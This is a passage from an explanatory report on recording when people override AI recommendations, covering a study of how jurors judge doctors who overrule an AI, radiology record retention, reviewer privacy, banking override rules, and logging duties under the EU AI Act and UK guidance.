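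All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers grouped the answers by the AI's recommendation, but the effect of overruling the AI is easier to see when the answers are grouped by the dose the patient received.

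| Group and dose given | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **US adults, standard dose** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **US adults, unusual dose** | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German physicians, standard dose** | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| **German physicians, unusual dose** | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| **German adults, standard dose** | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| **German adults, unusual dose** | 4.80 | 4.73 |

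In every row, the doctor looked less reasonable after overruling the AI, although the treatment and the harm were the same. Two of the differences, the German physicians' for the standard dose and the German adults' for the unusual one, were small enough to be due to chance. The doctor looked least reasonable when they rejected the AI's advice and also departed from standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor looked about as reasonable accepting its advice as rejecting it, because they were following either the AI or standard practice.

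A rating on a seven-point scale differs from a verdict, and real courts hear expert evidence about the particular patient. Still, the judgments of three groups in two countries tended in the same direction as those of the mock jurors in the brain-bleed case. In the formula for overriding, *O* therefore rises if the AI's output is on record. With *A* at 10, *c* at 2 and *O* doubled to 20, the reviewer would need to be 73% sure that the model was wrong before overriding it.

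### Whether to keep the evidence

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A hospital worried about lawsuits might conclude that it should delete the findings once the radiologist has signed the report.

Deleting these records would be a mistake for most hospitals. They could no longer find patients whose cancers a radiologist had dismissed, or notice that one program was producing too many false alarms. Deletion may not even help in court. The scan remains in the patient's file, so an expert for the patient could run the software on it years later. The hospital would then face the AI's correct finding without the records showing how often radiologists had been right to reject its other findings.

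The fear is still justified, and radiologists who expect to lose in court will order unnecessary scans. A hospital can reduce the risk by recording a first reading before the AI's output appears, keeping a short reason for rejecting a serious finding, and measuring the software's error rates on its own patients. Many US states protect hospital peer-review discussions from use in malpractice suits, but the protection often does not cover ordinary medical records. Before it starts logging, the hospital should therefore find out which entries a court could demand. It should not tell staff that a record is confidential unless the law makes it so.

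### The reviewer's privacy

A disagreement log is also a detailed record of the reviewer's working day. It can show how many seconds a moderator spent on each post, when they slowed down and how often they changed their mind. Replacing names with codes helps, but the employer usually holds the key that links them, and the only radiologist on a night shift is easy to identify without it.

The EU's AI Act addresses this in part. Article 26, in the wording reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, if the workers will be subject to it. It also makes the duty to keep the system's logs subject to data-protection law. But the article was written with the AI system in mind, and telling staff about a new system does not by itself tell them that someone will count their overrides, so an employer should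 explain both.

Privacy is a better reason to restrict access to the records than to stop recording. An engineer looking for faults in a model needs to know that one reviewer made all 12 overrides in a group, but not who it was, while an auditor checking for favouritism eventually needs the name. Timing data helps detect inattention but reveals a lot about a person, so an organisation could delete the exact times after a few months and keep only the order of events. Reviewers should also be able to see and correct their own entries, since the log may contain errors such as a misinterpreted report or a colleague's decision entered under their code.

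### Banking rules in Europe and the United States

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation covers banks that use their own risk ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override a rating model's inputs or outputs, and record each override and who was responsible. They must also analyse how the affected loans performed, including the results for each responsible person.

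In its June 2026 guide, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) sets out how it applies this rule to the banks it supervises. Banks should keep the interim ratings as well as the final one, with the reasons for any change. They should test whether the ratings separate good borrowers from bad better after the overrides than before. A large number of overrides could be a strong sign of a weak model. If overrides do not consistently make the ratings more accurate, the bank should tighten its rules on when staff may use them.

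The ECB's definition of an override includes changes to the model's inputs, so it covers an officer who dishonestly raises an applicant's income before the model runs. The bank can detect this only if the system keeps the original figure or the officer records the change. The definition does not cover an officer who leaves the rating alone but lends to someone below the bank's cut-off. That officer has overruled a policy, and the bank should document that decision separately.

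The ECB also wants tighter limits on overrides that make a borrower look safer than on those that make one look riskier, which is sensible for a supervisor worried about bank failures. If there are few favourable overrides, the limits may be the reason, so an auditor can't take the low number as evidence that the model treats good borrowers fairly. Where ratings depend mainly on human judgement, the ECB expects different analysts to re-rate a sample of borrowers independently, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from the analysts.

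Old overrides remain relevant when a bank replaces its model. A bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how to account for overrides when setting default rates for a new model that its staff had never used. The EBA answered that the bank should generally still use the earlier overrides. For example, a correction to an input still counts if the new model uses the same input. If the old ratings no longer fit, the bank should adjust its estimates where it can and add a margin for the uncertainty.

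The 2011 guidance for US banks warned about frequent or consistently helpful overrides, but its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has no passage on overrides. The replacement keeps the idea of effective challenge and recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, so a bank could still analyse overrides as part of that work.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. A US bank that wants to know whether its staff are correcting a language model's output or copying it will therefore have to set its own rules. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the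 law or an unsafe practice.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The Act does not expressly require anyone to record when an override happens.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This covers events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitoring it after sale, and to monitoring it in use. A reviewer's override is arguably relevant to all three, since repeated overrides can reveal a fault. But a developer could read the article as covering only what the software does, especially if reviewers enter their decisions in a separate program.

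The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Even this list does not expressly include what those people decided, so a log could name two officers who checked a face match without showing whether either rejected it.

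*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply where people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording when someone exercised oversight and who made the final decision. Courts do not have to accept this interpretation of the law. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over an airline chatbot, but it does not show that the extra fields help auditors. Its interpretation is still the safer one for a company designing a log now, because adding a field takes little work and nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded override later.

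Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The article itself adds that the period must suit the system's purpose. A loan may default after two years, and a slow-growing cancer may appear at the next screening, so an organisation that keeps logs for only six months could delete them before the outcome is known. Banks must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

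None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

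ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, could make the logging duty more concrete. It was still a draft in 2025. A common format would make products easier to compare, but an organisation would still have to connect the AI's log to the system where its reviewers record their decisions.

### The UK regulator's test of human review

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that received the Home Office complaint, has been more explicit about counting: its guidance on AI and data protection, as updated in 2023, advised organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accepted or rejected an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agreed and could not show that they had genuinely assessed the output, the law might treat their decisions as solely automated, which would bring extra safeguards for the people affected. The Data (Use and Access)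 Act 2025 has since changed the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation should check for newer ICO guidance before relying on these details.

The 2023 approach makes a record of agreements valuable to the organisation itself. If immigration officials accept 99% of a program's recommendations, checking their reasons for a random sample of acceptances against the case files could help to show that they genuinely assessed the recommendations.
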